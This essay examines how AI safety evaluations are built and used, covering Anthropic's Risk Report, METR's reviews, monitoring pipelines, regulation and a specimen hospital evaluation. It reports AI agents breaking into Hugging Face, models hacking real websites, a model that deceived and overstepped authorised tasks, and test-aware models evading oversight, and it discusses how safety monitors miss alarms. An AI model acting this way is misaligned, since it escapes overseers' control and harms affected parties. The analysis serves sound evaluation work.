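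A developer's own use of a model can cause harm long before release, when no one has yet tested the finished system. The outcome depends partly on how the company monitors that use and responds to warnings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arose long before the final stage of development, when outside evaluators usually receive a model. Apollo Research recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it is working to become such an evaluator, but a test of the final version cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

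### What a good score does license

Benchmarks are still useful. A developer can run one in hours, repeat it after every change and compare many systems on identical prompts, which is hard to do with incidents or real conversations. Kaur compares the field with medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to require larger trials with plans registered in advance, rather than to dismiss trials as uninformative.

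A bad score depends less on the four premises, since one confirmed harmful answer shows that a model can produce it. Hsu and Arnesen's results show that a bad score may exaggerate how often a model fails in use, so someone should read the failed answers. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad conduct on the grounds that the model thought the situation was simulated. OpenAI found that in 0.76% of its internal use, its models' reasoning described the situation as a simulation even though the work was real.

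Other evidence has errors too. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which they acknowledge they could not verify. Real conversations contain few examples of rare harms and reveal a failure only after a user has encountered it. A benchmark can also make an incident useful to others. The 100 simulated exercises, which grew out of AISI's July test, let the researchers compare eight models without exposing anyone to an attack.

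A good score therefore supports a claim about a particular kind of failure, and the claim must state its conditions. Suppose a hospital's assistant passes 520 independent prompts, and the evaluators set aside the 43% in which it recognised the test. The remaining prompts give an upper bound of 1.0% on the failure rate. The evaluators also judge that no kind of request is more than three times as common in the hospital as in those prompts, so the bound for the hospital is 3 × 1.0% = 3%. The hospital can then claim with 95% confidence that the assistant would fail on no more than about 3% of requests, provided that it has the same tools and that harm is defined as the scorer defined it.

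That is enough to rule out a system that fails often and to justify a supervised trial, but not to let the assistant advise patients alone. If the hospital can accept only one failure in 1,000 requests, it would need nearly 16,000 test prompts with no failures under the same assumptions. Drawing the prompts at random from its own patients' questions would reduce *M* to 1 and the number of prompts needed to about 5,300.

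## How do developers, evaluators and governments use the scores?

A developer deciding about a new model has to combine test scores with other evidence, such as staff opinions and records of real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how one company did this. The 186-page report, published in August, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. The scaling policy behind the report is voluntary and changes often, with three revisions taking effect between 29 April and 8 July (Anthropic, 2026).

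### The argument of the Risk Report

Anthropic calls a model's reasoning *misaligned* if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. For each kind of misalignment, the company breaks the risk into three quantities:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It then makes eight claims to support the conclusion that the total is low:

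| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of hidden reasoning and concealed actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour already observed |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Alignment tests, earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned training |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Similar evidence, with less confidence |
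| 5. Safeguards would probably limit the harm in claims 2 and 4 | Monitoring of internal use, and tests of the monitors |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm in claim 3 | Argument that relies partly on claim 1 |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Judgement about eight routes to catastrophe |
| 8. Risk from deliberate sabotage of a model is low | Judgement about its difficulty and people's motives |

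Claims 1, 3 and 5 depend most on test results. Claim 1, that the model lacks strong *covert capabilities* (the ability to evade oversight on purpose), matters most, because much of the later argument is that Anthropic looked for severe misalignment and did not find it. A severely misaligned model with these capabilities could leave the same clean record. Suppose testing and monitoring would expose 95% of severely misaligned models without covert capabilities, but only 20% of those with them. If claim 1 is certain and acceptable models always look clean, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 0.05. If there is a 10% chance that claim 1 is wrong, the ratio rises to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125, which makes the clean record much weaker evidence against severe misalignment.

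In a long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that a model able to deceive its overseers might also recognise the tests behind claim 1. Anthropic lists such evaluation awareness among the limitations of its own report.

The monitors behind claim 5 are also scorers and make the same two kinds of error. An AI model flags suspicious work, a second stage filters the flags, and staff read about 50 cases a week. According to Mowshowitz, the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the true alarms. Anthropic also learned only through a later review that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites.

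A safeguard's test score is also irrelevant wherever the safeguard is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Neither term has a strict definition, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders cannot use the rating in a decision rule based on expected loss.

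### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also judged that the risk was most likely low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

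The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited holds only until models improve, and those limits are becoming hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate R&D projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the earlier trend.

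Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D is AI doubling the pace of AI progress. To help judge whether a model has reached it, Anthropic uses CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so the 85% mark applies only to the remaining problems. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 led by just 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress.

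Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR derived a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. If that estimate had a standard error of only 0.1, there would be about a 38% chance that the true figure was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

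When tests become too easy, developers have to rely more on opinion. Anthropic lowered its confidence in its R&D assessment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, according to a news story on Webull. In February, Anthropic had already relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and agreed that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher, up to 17% of all staff might have thought otherwise. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR called the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because tests and experience after the model's release supported it.

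METR's evaluations vary in scope. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) did not check compliance with any policy threshold or assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could edit both summaries before METR approved the final text, and it could have vetoed the October review, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports continuing doubts about the science and independence of such work.

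### A release that poor results stopped

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived more and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

The public accounts don't include the scores, the pass mark, the number of test cases or how OpenAI checked its scorer. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model narrowly missed a standard fixed in advance or failed so badly that any reasonable standard would have stopped it. The decision is still fairly good evidence of a real problem, since OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Its approval is stronger evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem if the model passed new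 tests.

### What the published guidance asks for

In *Building strong safety evaluations*, Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. The definition covers both malicious requests and innocent ones, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Anthropic gives more specific criteria in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million grant programme.

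OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concentrates on a model's scaffold, which it calls the *harness*. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian member of the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, covers what evaluators should publish.

| Question | Anthropic's wellbeing criteria | OpenAI | AAIMES Network |
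|---|---|---|---|
| What is the test for? | Define exactly what passes and fails | State whether it tests capability, safeguards or a comparison | State the purpose and the context of use |
| Can readers trust the scorer? | Compare it with experts and publish the agreement | Check samples for cheating, refusals and broken tasks | Publish the judge's version and instructions, and the extent of human checks |
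| How much data? | At least 100 long conversations or 1,000 single questions | Report attempts, cost and computing budget | Give confidence intervals in almost all cases |
| How should evaluators compare systems? | Use a judge that is not one of the models tested, where possible | Keep tasks, scoring and budget the same | Check whether the intervals overlap |

All three require evaluators to describe exactly what they tested. For agents, this includes the harness, and Anthropic makes the same point in its guidance for engineers. OpenAI gives two examples of how much these details can affect results. A tenfold increase in the computing budget improved results on one of AISI's cyberattack tests by up to 59%. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating.

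OpenAI also distinguishes testing what a model can do at its best from comparing models under equal conditions. Evaluators should choose the harness that suits the model when testing its best performance, but use a shared harness or a set of harnesses fixed beforehand when comparing models. If results are still improving at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

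None of the three guidance documents in the table states how accurate a judge must be or calls for a positive control. Anthropic's minimum sample sizes are modest. Even if no failures were observed, the true failure rate could still be about 3% for 100 independent conversations and 0.3% for 1,000 questions. OpenAI's list of what to report omits statistical uncertainty. In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should test for misalignment, the property that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

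The AAIMES Network calculates that a score of 83 out of 100 has an interval from 74% to 89%, and concludes that a rival scoring 87 may be no better. The conclusion is right, although overlapping intervals are an unreliable test, as explained earlier. Even if the rival got every question right that the first system did, plus four more, two equally good systems would produce a result at least that one-sided by chance one time in eight.

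In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading a safety evaluation the way scientists read a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The article does not define a valid test or set a sample size, error rate or passing score. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show compliance, evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but evaluators must decide how much of each is enough.

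California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so a developer that used a weak test and described it accurately would probably comply.

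New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers (November 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature first passed, in June 2025, also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests. The final act is closer to California's law.

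Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers. It is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework could approve a company that correctly ran a poor benchmark. To detect that the benchmark was poor, the auditor would need the prompts, the answers and a sample of human verdicts.

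Laws that rely on a company's own framework also give it a reason to promise little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its scaling policy and has no binding rules on internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. METR (2025) offers a free template for a framework that meets legal requirements, with a chapter on evaluation standards, but says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

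### One score to limit progress

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web (November 2026), the suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

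perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Measuring perplexity requires no judge or rubric, and a model makes so many predictions on a long text that the noise is small. Perplexity can also show improvement even after models have solved every task in an ordinary benchmark.

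Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, tools or a better harness can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so two systems with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do.

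Companies would also have to agree on which text to test on and which unit to measure in. Suppose model A divides a passage into 25 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while model B divides it into 20 longer tokens and has a perplexity of 5. B predicts the passage better despite its higher perplexity, because it needs only 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46.4 bits to encode it, while A needs 25 × log₂ 4 = 50. Measuring bits per character solves this problem. Choosing the text is harder, because developers can train on a public text and outsiders cannot check results on a private one.

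A limit would also reverse companies' usual incentive to score well, because a company near the limit would benefit from a model that predicted the test text badly but did everything else well. Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only basis for a limit, but perplexity could still serve as an early warning alongside tests of dangerous abilities. A sudden improvement would be a reason to run those tests sooner.

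### A specimen report

The following example applies the published guidance to a small decision. The hospital, the systems and the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace assistant B with assistant A for drafting replies to patients. A nurse reads every draft before it goes out. |
| Rule set before the test | Start a trial if A's unsafe rate is plausibly below 3% and A is at most 0.5 points worse than B. |
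| Systems | The exact versions, instructions and search tools that the hospital would use |
| Definition of unsafe | A reply that could delay emergency care or that recommends a harmful dose |
| Sample | 1,000 messages drawn at random from last year's, one per patient. Each system answered each message once. |
| Scorer | Two physicians who did not know which system wrote each reply. They disagreed on 34 of the 2,000 replies, and a third physician decided those. |
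| Check on the scorer | The physicians caught 46 of 50 dangerous errors that colleagues had inserted into other replies (92%; interval 81% to 97%). |
| Result | A: 12 unsafe replies, or 1.2% (interval 0.7% to 2.1%). B: 30, or 3.0% (2.1% to 4.3%). |
| Paired difference | Only A was unsafe on 6 messages and only B on 24. A's rate is 1.8 points lower (interval 0.7 to 2.9). |
| Other scorers | AI judge X flagged 4.1% of A's replies and 5.6% of B's (A better by 0.2 to 2.8 points). AI judge Y flagged 6.3% and 5.9% (between 1.9 points worse and 1.1 better). |
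| Conflicts of interest | The maker of A provided free access but did not see the messages or the results before publication. |
| Claim supported | On messages like last year's, A drafts fewer unsafe replies than B, and its unsafe rate is probably below 3%. |
| Claims not supported | That A is safe without a nurse, or that it is safe for children. Only 60 messages concerned children, and A gave one unsafe reply to them, so its rate there could be as high as 9%. |

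The physicians may have missed some unsafe replies. If they caught only 81%, the low end of the interval, A's upper bound would rise from 2.1% to about 2.6%, which is still within the rule. The result depends more on the choice of scorer. On judge Y's scores, A could be 1.9 points worse than B and would fail the second part of the rule. The physicians therefore reread the 53 replies from A that they had passed but judge Y had flagged. They changed none of their verdicts, and found that 38 of them mentioned a dangerous dose to warn against it. A sceptical manager could ask an outside physician to read the same 53 replies.

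The hospital's managers still have to work out what the rates would mean for patients. If patients send 40,000 messages a year, A would draft about 480 unsafe replies and B about 1,200. If nurses catch 90% of them, about 48 and 120 would reach patients. The managers should measure the share that nurses catch during the trial, because if it fell to 75% with A, about 120 unsafe replies would still reach patients and the benefit of switching would disappear.
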